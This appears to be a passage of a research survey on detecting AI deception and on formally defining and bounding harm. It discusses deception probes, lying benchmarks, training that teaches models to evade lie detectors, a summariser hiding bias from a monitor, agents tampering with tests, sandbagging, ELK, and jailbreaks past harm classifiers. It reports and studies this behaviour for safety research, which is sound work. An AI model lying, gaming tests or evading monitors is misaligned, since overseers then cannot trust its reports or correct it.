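- **T has a false belief.** T counts as believing that S is strong if it acts as it would after seeing that this was true, and would have acted differently after seeing that it was false. T holds back, but would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak.
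- **S does not share the belief.** S defends whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour doesn't depend on being strong, and it doesn't count as believing that it is.
- **S intends to cause T's decision.** If T were certain not to attack, a weak S would retreat and get 3 points. It gives up one point only to influence T.

In a game this small, a computer can check every possible case. Sahbane and colleagues use such a check to stop an agent from learning deceptive policies. But someone has to supply the game's causal structure, the probabilities, each player's goals, the target's policy, an honest policy for comparison, and the proposition that the deception is about. Nobody can write down a chatbot's goals, and people want a detector largely to find out what those goals are.

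### How a probe reads a model's activations

Many researchers look for signs of deception inside the model instead. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of one). A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes these activations as its input. It multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability. Writing a for the activations and w for the weights:

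**probability of deception = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))**

For example, suppose there are only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and b is −1. The total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 82%. Training finds the weights that best separate two sets of labelled examples.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built an influential probe of this kind for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, describe the procedure:

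1. Researchers pair factual statements with two kinds of instruction. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) gives an example, in which the model should pretend to be either "an honest person" or "a deceptive person" making statements about the world.
2. They cut off the end of each statement and record the activations on the last five tokens that remain.
3. They train the probe to tell from these activations which instruction the model received.
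4. To score a new answer, they average the probe's output over the answer's tokens.
5. They set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary answers to everyday requests.

The training labels therefore record whether someone told the model to be deceptive, not whether it deceived anyone. The researchers hoped the same pattern of activations would appear in more realistic lies. Their test sets included role-playing scenarios, two versions of a story about insider trading, and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reuses four of the test sets.

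*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) summarises the results as an AUROC of up to 0.99, with the probe catching 95% to 99% of deceptive answers at a false alarm rate of 1%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

But Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the catch rate only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code pooled the token scores from all the ordinary answers and set the threshold at their 99th percentile. The method as described averages the scores within each answer and sets the threshold so that 1% of ordinary answers exceed it. With the threshold set that way, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive answers in the role-playing set instead of 96%. The apparent mistake doesn't affect the AUROC,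 which doesn't depend on the threshold.

*Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on Qwen models also detected deception in two other model families, Phi-3 and SmolLM2, and across several languages. Instructions to lie were longer than instructions to be honest, so the researchers padded the honest ones from about 43 tokens to 73 and repeated the language tests to check that the probe wasn't merely detecting length. This is good evidence that different models represent prompted lies in similar ways. It doesn't establish whether a model that lies without being instructed to would show the same pattern.

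### What benchmarks count as a lie

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, try to establish what a model believes before they call its answer a lie. They define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending the receiver to accept the statement. They treat a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pressures it to lie.

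Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The model answers a prompt that gives it a reason to say something false, such as a request for a press statement. It also answers a neutral question about the same fact three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, two indirect questions. An LLM judge identifies the answer each reply implies, and a program compares these answers. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the model has no belief on the matter and can't have lied.

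The ten models that Ren and colleagues list, all long superseded, lied in 27% to 63% of the examples. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more. Measuring honesty separately from accuracy improves on tests that count every false answer as dishonest.

However, the labels depend on a learned evaluator. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic result 86.4% of the time. If the hand labels are right, a perfect lie detector would appear wrong on about one example in seven. The researchers also built the intent to mislead into the scenarios but did not check each answer for it.

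As another check, they asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied, and its replies matched the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time. But self-reports are a weak standard because some models produce false confessions. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations. Between 17.5% and 20% of its answers were false confessions, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

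Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) cover more kinds of lie in Liars' Bench, three of which *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes:

| Test | What the model does | When the answer counts as a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | Follows an instruction to convince the user of something false about itself | It contradicts the model's established belief |
| Gender Secret | Keeps the user's gender secret, after training that taught it the gender | It denies knowing, although other answers show that it knows |
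| Harm-Pressure Choice | Answers a science question from a user with a harmful purpose | It contradicts the answer the model gives in harmless contexts |

Results on this benchmark were much worse than the early results. Cooney and colleagues report that a probe like that of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and an older type of detector both had near-chance balanced accuracy in many settings. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is chance.

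Some of the apparent failures may come from wrong labels. Cooney and colleagues had another model check Llama 3.3 70B's answers in the Harm-Pressure test, and it disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" labels. The checker can be wrong too, but manual spot-checks suggested that roughly a third of the questions behind the test have a faulty answer key. On those questions, a model that changes to the right answer can be mislabeled as lying.

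### Reflex, role-play or a changed belief

Smith and colleagues argue that correcting the answer keys would not be enough, because misleading behaviour can have explanations other than strategy, such as reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct, while a poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks.

One team trained a model to assess loan applications. One copy of the model summarised each application, and another copy read the summary and made the decision. The training data rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The first copy learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which allowed the second to make the biased decision anyway.

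The model may have planned to conceal the information from the monitor, or training may have reinforced a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities, without the model representing the monitor at all. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, because the training task was so narrow, but they say finding out would take real investigation. For example, researchers could tell the model that nobody is checking the summaries and see whether it starts to mention nationality. If nothing changed, that would suggest a habit, although the model might also have disbelieved them.

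Another explanation is role-play. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. After an incident that nobody else knows about, the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also described its own ramrod-straight posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK's procedure would label this answer a lie. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was guarding anything. If it was playing a role, it was no more trying to deceive anyone than an actor speaking false lines is.

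They tested this by asking several Google models whether MASK's instructions looked like ones from real use. All the models except Gemma judged most groups of MASK instructions much less plausible than a comparison set from real users. When asked to guess the job of the person who wrote the MASK instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered "AI safety researcher". But the question itself may have prompted this answer, so the test doesn't show that the model had detected anything odd while playing the agent.

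A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen under ordinary questioning, but not when they had told it to "pretend" to be Qwen. A request to stop role-playing also almost always made it drop the characters from MASK. A benchmark that compared the "Qwen" answers with what Gemini says elsewhere would count them as lies, although Gemini may have believed it was Qwen.

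### Five ways around the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and conclude that none is enough by itself. The simplest is to detect known falsehoods and ignore intent. Known falsehoods are easier to produce than strategic deception, and a detector could be combined with follow-up questions about what the model is doing. But someone still has to find out what the model believes. If a model learns to give a wrong answer whenever a certain phrase appears, it may know that the answer is wrong, or it may have learned that the phrase changes which answer is right. It is also unclear whether a line of fiction should count as a falsehood. The loan summaries may also have misled without containing any false statements.

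**Written reasoning** gives clearer labels. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and if that includes a plan to mislead the user, the label is in little doubt. But this reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. A test set labelled this way would count deceptive answers as honest whenever the model hadn't written out its plan to deceive, so a detector could score perfectly by recognising words about lying. The models of 2025 needed written reasoning to carry out complicated plans, but later models may not.

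**Cases found in the wild**, such as a coding agent that tampers with tests to pass them, don't depend on an artificial story. An agent's actions also reveal more about its beliefs than conversation does. But its actions have more possible explanations, and may just be a reflex that training rewarded. Smith and colleagues think such cases are worth detecting because of the harm they cause, whether or not they count as strategic.

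Developers could also hope for **generalisation** from simple lies to strategic ones. Smith and colleagues accept that this might happen, but they object that nobody can check without confirmed examples of strategic deception, and that a developer would want such evidence before pausing a deployment because of an alarm. One comparison in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* illustrates the difficulty. It reports the best of many specialised probes for each set of lies, but a developer facing a new kind of lie has no labels for choosing the best probe.

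The remaining workaround is to fine-tune a test model to hold a chosen belief and lie about it, so that researchers know in advance when it is lying. But training shapes the model's behavior, and checking whether it has also acquired the belief is as hard as checking what the original model believed. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said.

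### Testing detectors on models that were trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models, based on Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6, and kept only examples in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. One model had learned that the user is a woman. It used the feminine form of the verb when a user asked it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, but when the user asked directly about their gender, it replied that it had no information.

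The researchers also checked whether the belief affected the models' behaviour on tasks unlike those in training. The gender models acted on it in 60% of cases with Qwen 3.5 and 78% with Qwen 3.6. This is better evidence of a belief than the denial alone, because memorising the denial would not explain a change in a model's French.

They then compared four detectors on these models and on models that had merely received an instruction to lie. The table shows balanced accuracy.

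| Detector | What it uses | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | Yes-or-no answers to 50 unrelated follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| LLM judge | The written reasoning and the answer | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 |

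Two of the detectors did no better than guessing on trained lies. The first probe still had an AUROC of 0.75, so it usually gave lies higher scores than honest answers, but the threshold set on ordinary answers was too high. A lower threshold might have caught more of the lies, but a developer would need labelled lies of the same kind to choose it.

The LLM judge did well partly because the researchers had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the lie, and the judge could read the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues recognise a more general circularity. To prove that a model is lying, researchers must detect the lie in at least one setting, so their test set can contain only lies that some method can detect, and the measured miss probability leaves out all others.

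Across 31 open models, all four detectors tended to work better on prompted lies when the model was more capable, perhaps because such models represent honesty more clearly. Nobody has shown the same trend for trained lies. Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors could plausibly help as one auditing tool among several, where a moderate signal is useful. They think detectors are far from being able to support a claim such as "we are 95% confident that this model doesn't believe it has a hidden goal".

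### Training with a lie detector in the loop

Developers who use a detector's verdicts in training also put the detector under optimisation pressure. Cundy and Gleave studied when this makes a model more honest and when it makes the model worse. They avoided having to establish what the model believes by counting an answer as deceptive only if it contradicted information in the prompt. In one example, an internal log records that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The honest answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. Their dataset contains about 65,000 such pairs.

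They trained a probe on 5% of the pairs, using the correct labels. For the rest, they simulated labellers who like a lie if they don't notice it but penalise one that the probe flags. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 point and a detected lie −1. If the probe catches a share s of lies, a lie chosen at random earns an average of:

**2(1 − s) − s = 2 − 3s**

This exceeds the reward for telling the truth only if s is below one third. But with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries out many answers, over 85% of answers became deceptive once the detector caught less than about 70% to 75% of lies, a much higher threshold than a developer might expect from that calculation. Training had favoured the lies that the detector missed.

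| Training method | Share of lies the detector catches | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, so the model has much less opportunity to discover which lies succeed. DPO kept deception below 25% for realistic detectors. A strong penalty for moving away from the reference model also reduced deception. With GRPO and a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to about 90% undetected lies, but increasing the penalty brought deception towards zero. The penalty mattered much less with a detector that caught about 90% of lies.

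Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies in the relevant setting, a strong penalty, limited exploration and a separate monitor that is not used in training. Their experiments used one dataset and models with at most 8 billion parameters, which already had some training in honesty. Cundy and Gleave are unsure whether larger models would behave the same way, because larger models may learn from fewer undetected lies.

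The recommendation about catch rates is also hard to follow where it matters most. In this dataset the truth was in the prompt, so the researchers could measure how many lies the detector caught. A developer worried about strategic deception has no such measurement. If they believed their detector caught 95% of lies when it caught 57%, they could train a model to lie while thinking they were making it honest.

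### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a related problem that doesn't involve the model's intentions. An AI system protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system includes a predictor, a trained model that forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system carries out the sequence whose predicted video people rate most highly.

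Some of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. A sequence might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look perfect. But to forecast that video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, means getting a model to report such facts.

A natural approach is to train a reporter, an additional part of the model that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can provide training labels for simple cases where they are sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts what the predictor represents into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as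 its answer.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label a person would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief visibly takes it | No | No | No |
| A convincing fake replaces it | No | Yes | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like the top two rows, where both reporters match every label, so the labels don't favour the honest reporter. If people incorrectly labelled some cases like the bottom row, training would favour the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

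Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to improve the labels. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to fool an observer and then labels what really happened. A reporter that copied the observer would get these cases wrong. A reporter that simulated a much more thorough person, who checked for every trick a human could think of, would get them right but still miss tampering that relied on physics no human understands.

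AI assistants could teach people more physics, but a reporter could simulate the better-informed people too. The predictor might also learn things from its training data that people and their assistants could not work out with a similar amount of computing. Christiano and colleagues present this as a worst-case argument that the training could produce the wrong reporter, but they find it plausible that direct translation would be the most natural thing for a model to learn.

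Similarly, a deception probe trained only on lies that people can recognise may learn to detect either lies or what people would call lies.

### Attempts to get the honest reporter

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, ran a contest for solutions. Its announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, said that the researchers could describe a case in which every training strategy they had thought of would fail. *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a human simulator answers "yes" whether the diamond is real or fake, and so its answers vary too little. But a reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations consistent with the video. Its answers would then vary more without being more truthful.

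Experiments on real models have been more encouraging than the worst-case analysis. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model given Bob's name was trained to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

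The researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions, where a person could check the answers, and tested them on Bob's hard ones. A probe that followed Bob's mistakes would have an AUROC of about 0.53, and one with full access to the truth would have about 0.87. The best method recovered 75% of this gap, for an AUROC of about 0.79. When the test questions were no harder than the training ones, it recovered 89%. So the models often represented the right answer while giving the wrong one, and a probe could find the right answer without being trained on any examples of Bob's behaviour.

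Mallen and colleagues also tried flagging unusual internal activity instead of extracting the answer. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, again without examples of untruthful behaviour. However, a name in the prompt marked every untruthful case, which may make these cases easier to detect than real ones. The models had at most 12 billion parameters. The researchers also knew the answers to all the questions, so the experiments could not include a case that humans don't understand.

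More recent work tries to make the tests or the training more realistic. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* proposes using models that already withhold information, so researchers don't have to train a secret into them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a model with evaluators of varying quality and telling it how good each evaluator is. When developers use the model, they ask it for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve.

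This might lead the model to answer from the information it has, or from a prediction of what a more careful person would believe. To tell these apart, researchers would need cases that fool even a very careful person, and some other way to find out the truth in those cases.

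## Can harm be defined formally and its probability bounded?

Harm is easier to define than deception in one respect, because it depends on what happens to people and what would have happened to them otherwise, rather than on what a model believes or intends. Causal models can express both the actual outcome and the alternative. They describe a situation with variables and equations for how each variable depends on others. To find out what would have happened otherwise, one changes a variable's value and recalculates everything that depends on it.

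### Two formal definitions

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, add two numbers to a causal model. A utility measures how good each outcome is for the person concerned, and a default utility sets the level below which an outcome can count as harm. An action harms the person if both of these conditions hold:

- The utility of the outcome is below the default.
- Taking this action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

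A simple "but for" test of causation can miss harm. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later his body is hit by a cannonball that would have killed him anyway. Without the heart attack he would still have died, so the test implies that the heart attack did him no harm. Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation that can hold some facts as they actually were. The cannonball didn't kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he survives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

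The default separates harming someone from failing to help them. A waiter in the United States normally expects a tip, so a customer who leaves none harms him. In a country where nobody expects tips, the same customer does not harm the waiter, even though a tip would have made him better off. The causal structure and the utilities are the same in both cases, and only the default differs.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default action instead of a default utility. They compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had taken that action:

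**harm = expected value of max(0, utility after the default action − actual utility)**

The expectation is needed because nobody knows for certain what the default action would have led to. The maximum prevents benefits from cancelling harms, so a treatment that saves one patient and kills another has still caused harm.

### One disease and two treatments

Both groups of researchers analyse the same example. A disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover by themselves. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. The survival rate is 80% with either treatment, but Richens and colleagues point out that doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1.

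In their causal model, three traits vary independently among patients. In a group of 1,000 patients, half would be robust enough to recover untreated, 40% would be resistant to Treatment 1, and 20% would be allergic to Treatment 2.

With Treatment 1, the 200 patients who are resistant and not robust die. All of them would have died untreated, so if the default action is no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody. With Treatment 2, the 200 allergic patients die. Half of them were robust and would have recovered untreated, so Treatment 2 harms 100.

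In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers and colleagues compare all three options with each other and take a cure as the default, since effective treatments exist. Treatment 2 then harms all 200 patients it kills, because the allergic reaction caused their deaths even if the disease would have killed some of them later. Treatment 1 harms 160 patients, who would have survived with Treatment 2. The other 40 patients who die under Treatment 1 were allergic to Treatment 2, so no option would have saved them.

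| Per 1,000 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | No treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 200 | 200 | 500 |
| Harmed, by the measure of Richens and colleagues | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Harmed, by the definition of Beckers and colleagues | 160 | 200 | 460 |

The last figure follows from the same reasoning, because all but 40 of the 500 who die untreated would have survived with one of the treatments.

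Both approaches rank Treatment 1 as less harmful than Treatment 2, but they disagree about how harmful it is to give no treatment. Beckers and colleagues object that, by Richens and colleagues' measure, a doctor who treated nobody would harm nobody, which seems to favour doing nothing over Treatment 2. It does if the doctor only minimises harm, but Richens and colleagues subtract harm, multiplied by a weight λ, from the expected utility. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so doing nothing scores higher only if λ is above 3.

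Richens and colleagues have their own counterexample to the definition of Beckers and colleagues. An officer sees one of his soldiers drowning. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot the soldier if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sniper never fired, a rescue would have succeeded, so by the definition the officer harmed the soldier. This is a strange answer, because the soldier would have died whatever the officer did, even though holding facts fixed in this way gives a sensible answer in the Batman case. The measure proposed by Richens and colleagues can give sensible answers in both cases, but only because the person applying it chooses which causal paths to count.

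### The judgments that the definitions require

A computer can calculate either kind of harm once someone has supplied the default, the utilities and the causal model. The choice of each can change the result.

The default depends on what people are entitled to expect. Suppose a doctor doesn't treat a patient with the disease above, and the patient dies. If guidelines required Treatment 1, that is the natural default, and it would have given the patient a 60% chance of surviving. If a passer-by with no duty of care did nothing instead, the natural default is no treatment, and the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to the practitioner. Beckers and colleagues also give no general method for choosing one. They consider it an advantage that people who disagree about euthanasia can express this as a difference in the default.

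Changing the default can also change which treatment has the lower expected harm. In another example from *Quantifying Harm*, medication keeps a patient stable (utility 0.5), while surgery either cures the patient (utility 1) or kills them (utility 0). Suppose the risk of death is 5%. If the default is full health, medication causes a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of 0.05. If the patient has grown used to the medication and the default is 0.5, medication causes no harm and surgery an expected harm of 0.025.

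Defining harm in terms of utilities requires choosing whose preferences they reflect. Beckers and colleagues usually use the affected person's own, but they suggest that a parent's might be more suitable for deciding whether refusing a child ice cream is harmful.

**The causal model** determines which alternatives are considered. Suppose a self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead, with 8 seconds to impact, and steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. The manufacturer allows drivers 10 seconds to react, so it gave the car only two options, to hit the fence or to hit the other car, which would have injured Bob more severely. Bob says he would have avoided both if the car had alerted him. Beckers and colleagues define strict harm, which excludes cases where the alternative would have been worse. The car harmed Bob under the manufacturer's model, but did not strictly harm him.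 If the model also includes the option of alerting Bob, and he is as good a driver as he thinks, then the car did strictly harm him. Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which causal model is right, and the definition doesn't settle that.

Data can't fully determine the causal model either. A patient can't both receive Treatment 2 and go without it, so no trial can show how many of the people it killed would have recovered untreated. The figure of 10% assumes that allergy and robustness are independent. If every allergic patient would have died of the disease, the figure is 0%, and if every one would have recovered, it is 20%. The survival rates are the same in all three cases. When the model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper bound on the probability of harm, which is safe but cautious. This bound is also 20% for Treatment 1, because ruling out deaths from that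 treatment requires knowing how it works.

A reward based only on outcomes can't reliably steer a system away from harm. Richens and colleagues prove this for any reward that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, which includes reward models trained on human feedback. If the person's utility depends enough on outcomes, there is some change in the environment after which maximising the reward can select a needlessly harmful action, even after retraining. The proof constructs environments with identical statistics but different amounts of harm, so such a reward can't reflect the difference. The proof does not show that such a change is likely.

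Dalrymple and colleagues call a causal definition of this kind an appealing starting point for a safety specification. It replaces the vague word "harm" with several narrower questions, some of which have measurable answers. But applying it to a chatbot would still require estimating from text whether a user is ill, what they will do with an answer and what they would have done without it, and a learned model would probably make those estimates. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm relative to an AI system's own internal model. If that model is bad, the expected harm calculated from it could be zero even when the system hurts someone.

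### Is a complete specification of harm impossible?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that better algorithms and more data can't solve this problem, because a complete specification is impossible for any system "where harm is defined external to its specifications". The argument uses information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. Let O be whether a case is really harmful and I the system's specification. The entropy H(O) is the uncertainty about O before consulting the specification, and the mutual information I(O; I) is the amount of that uncertainty which the specification removes. The claim is that some always remains:

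**I(O; I) < H(O)**

The proof assumes that harm contains information that the specification lacks. This is the same as assuming the conclusion, that the remaining uncertainty about harm, H(O) − I(O; I), is above zero. Without the assumption, information theory gives only I(O; I) ≤ H(O), which allows the two to be equal. For example, they are equal for a boiler if the only harm is an explosion that occurs exactly when the pressure exceeds 10 bar, and the specification forbids exactly those pressures. The specification then captures everything about the boiler's physics that matters for harm, even though the physics is external to it.

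Young's assumption may well be true of harm in general, because people keep discovering new kinds of harm and no rulebook anticipates all of them. This is a reasonable empirical reason to expect specifications to be incomplete, but the theorem does not strengthen it.

Mutual information is also a poor measure of safety. Suppose 1% of cases are harmful, and a specification flags 80% of those and nothing else. The entropy of whether a case is harmful is 0.081 bits, and the specification captures 0.060 bits, or 74%. A specification that flagged every harmless case and passed every harmful one would capture 100%, because reversing its verdicts would always give the right answer. A rule can also prevent every harm of some kind while describing that harm very incompletely. For example, forbidding a car to move prevents it from hitting pedestrians, but is a very incomplete description of when it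 would hit one.

Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* adds arguments from computational complexity, including that checking its own meaning is intractable for a system even in simplified forms. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects similar results, such as a proof that no general procedure can decide whether a sufficiently powerful kind of system is aligned on every input. The paper acknowledges that these are worst-case results, which don't imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify. Engineers can choose systems and properties that are easier to check.

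A more informative kind of theorem gives the minimum amount of information a specification must contain. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) derives how many bits a reward function must carry about the true one to be safe, given how well the system must perform and which outcomes it can bring about. One condition is that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so a system that knows it is bad to poison one person could infer nothing about poisoning another. Real values have far more structure, so a short rule can cover many outcomes, and the number of bits needed in practice may be much smaller.

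### A harm filter built from written categories

Developers already deploy incomplete specifications of harm. Anthropic introduced constitutional classifiers in 2025 to stop its Claude models from helping people make weapons capable of mass casualties. They don't attempt to define harm. They work from a written list of forbidden categories of content, together with neighbouring categories that are allowed, such as ordinary chemistry questions. The method has four steps:

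1. People write the categories in plain language.
2. A language model generates many example requests and answers for each category, then varies their wording, language and style.
3. Developers train classifiers on these examples, one to read users' requests and another to read the model's answers.
4. When a classifier's score passes a threshold, the system blocks the exchange.

If a new danger appears, the developers can add a category and generate new examples within days, without asking people to write thousands of dangerous texts.

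In Anthropic's early tests, the classifiers blocked the great majority of attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by less than half a percentage point, and the cost of running the model rose by about a quarter. Later versions of the classifiers were much cheaper to run. A few participants in a public challenge still got past every stage of the protection.

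The filter is a learned evaluator, so, as in Constitutional AI, it can inherit a misreading from the model that writes its training examples. Users also search for its mistakes, so its miss probability on generated attacks may not hold for future attacks. The categories help because they are much narrower than "harm". Experts can usually agree whether a text gives practical help with a particular weapon without first settling a default or anyone's utility. The people who wrote the list of categories settled those questions when they decided what to include.

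### World model, specification and verifier

A filter of this kind comes with test results but no proof. The guaranteed safe AI architecture of Dalrymple and colleagues aims for a quantitative guarantee using three components. A world model predicts what each possible action would lead to, with a measure of uncertainty. A safety specification identifies unacceptable states. A verifier checks whether an action, or a policy for choosing actions, could lead to such a state, or how probable that is.

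Suppose an AI system proposes how long to heat a boiler that is now at 7 bar and must stay below 10. The world model gives a pressure rise of between 0.5 and 0.8 bar a minute. Heating for 3 minutes leads to at most 9.4 bar, so the verifier approves it. Heating for 4 minutes could lead to 10.2 bar, so the verifier rejects it. The AI system can be opaque, because the check doesn't depend on how it reached its answer. But the guarantee does depend on the maximum rate of 0.8 bar a minute, so it doesn't hold if a faulty burner can raise the pressure faster.

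A boiler's safety specification is a number, but the specification for an AI agent with access to email and a bank account might need to use the word "harm", and the world model would have to predict how people react.

### The cautious theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask what a verifier can guarantee when nobody knows which world model is right. They represent harm as a variable H that is 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Their framework works with any yes-or-no definition of harm, including the causal ones, and does not specify where the information about harm comes from.

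A theory is a complete account of how the data arise, and each theory gives a probability of harm for any proposed action. The system starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it as observations arrive, which gives the posterior:

**posterior ∝ prior × probability of the observations under the theory**

A natural approach would be to average the theories' harm estimates, weighted by the posterior. But if the true theory is in a small minority, its warning almost disappears from the average. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for a cautious theory, one that is still plausible and predicts a lot of harm. In the simpler version of their result, this is the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability. They prove that after enough observations its harm estimate is at least as high as the true probability, under these conditions:

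- The theories can be listed one by one, even if the list is infinite.
- The true theory is on the list, with a prior above zero.
- No two theories give the same probabilities to all observations.
- The observations are independent and come from the same source.

The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough. The last condition also fails for an agent that learns as it acts, because its earlier observations affect what it does and sees next.

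Another version drops the last two conditions. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the sum of its own posterior and those of all theories ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest harm estimate among the kept theories. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm at every step.

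Here is a small example with three theories about a proposed action.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product | Share of running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% | 100% |
| B | 25% | 1% | 0.25% | 26% |
| C | 5% | 20% | 1.00% | 5% |

Suppose the developer accepts actions with up to a 2% probability of harm. The weighted average is the sum of the products, 1.3%, so averaging allows the action. Theory C has the highest product, so the simpler rule uses its estimate of 20% and blocks the action.

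For the other rule, suppose each theory started with a prior of one third and the developer wants 95% confidence. Then α must be below 0.05/3, or about 1.7%. Theory C's share of 5% is higher, so it stays in the set and again blocks the action. With α at 10%, the rule would drop theory C and allow the action, but the guarantee would hold with less than 70% confidence.

Caution can block too many actions when there are many theories. With a million equally probable theories, 95% confidence requires α to be below 1 in 20 million. Almost any theory that the data haven't ruled out can then block an action, and a few of the million will probably predict disaster from any action.

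Bengio and colleagues observed this trade-off in a simulated game. An agent chose among ten actions whose rewards depended on ten unknown yes-or-no values, which gives 1,024 possible theories. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the game exploded, which counted as harm. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With α close to 1, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion. At intermediate values, it did slightly better or slightly worse than simple averaging. The 95% guarantee would have required α below about 1 in 20,000.

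### Harm, or harm as recorded

The theorem holds only if the true theory, including the true theory of harm, is on the list. In one theory, H might be 1 when harm occurs, and in another, H might be 1 when somebody records harm. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories predict the same data, so no amount of data can favour either. If the recording ever fails, the new data will favour the second theory, which is wrong. This is close to the problem of the direct translator and the human simulator in the guarded vault.

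The cautious rule has an advantage here because, with a small enough α, it very probably keeps both theories for as long as the records remain accurate. If tampering with the records is harmful under the true theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt. This protects a recording process that works at the start, but it wouldn't help if the people keeping the records had never recognised a certain kind of harm.

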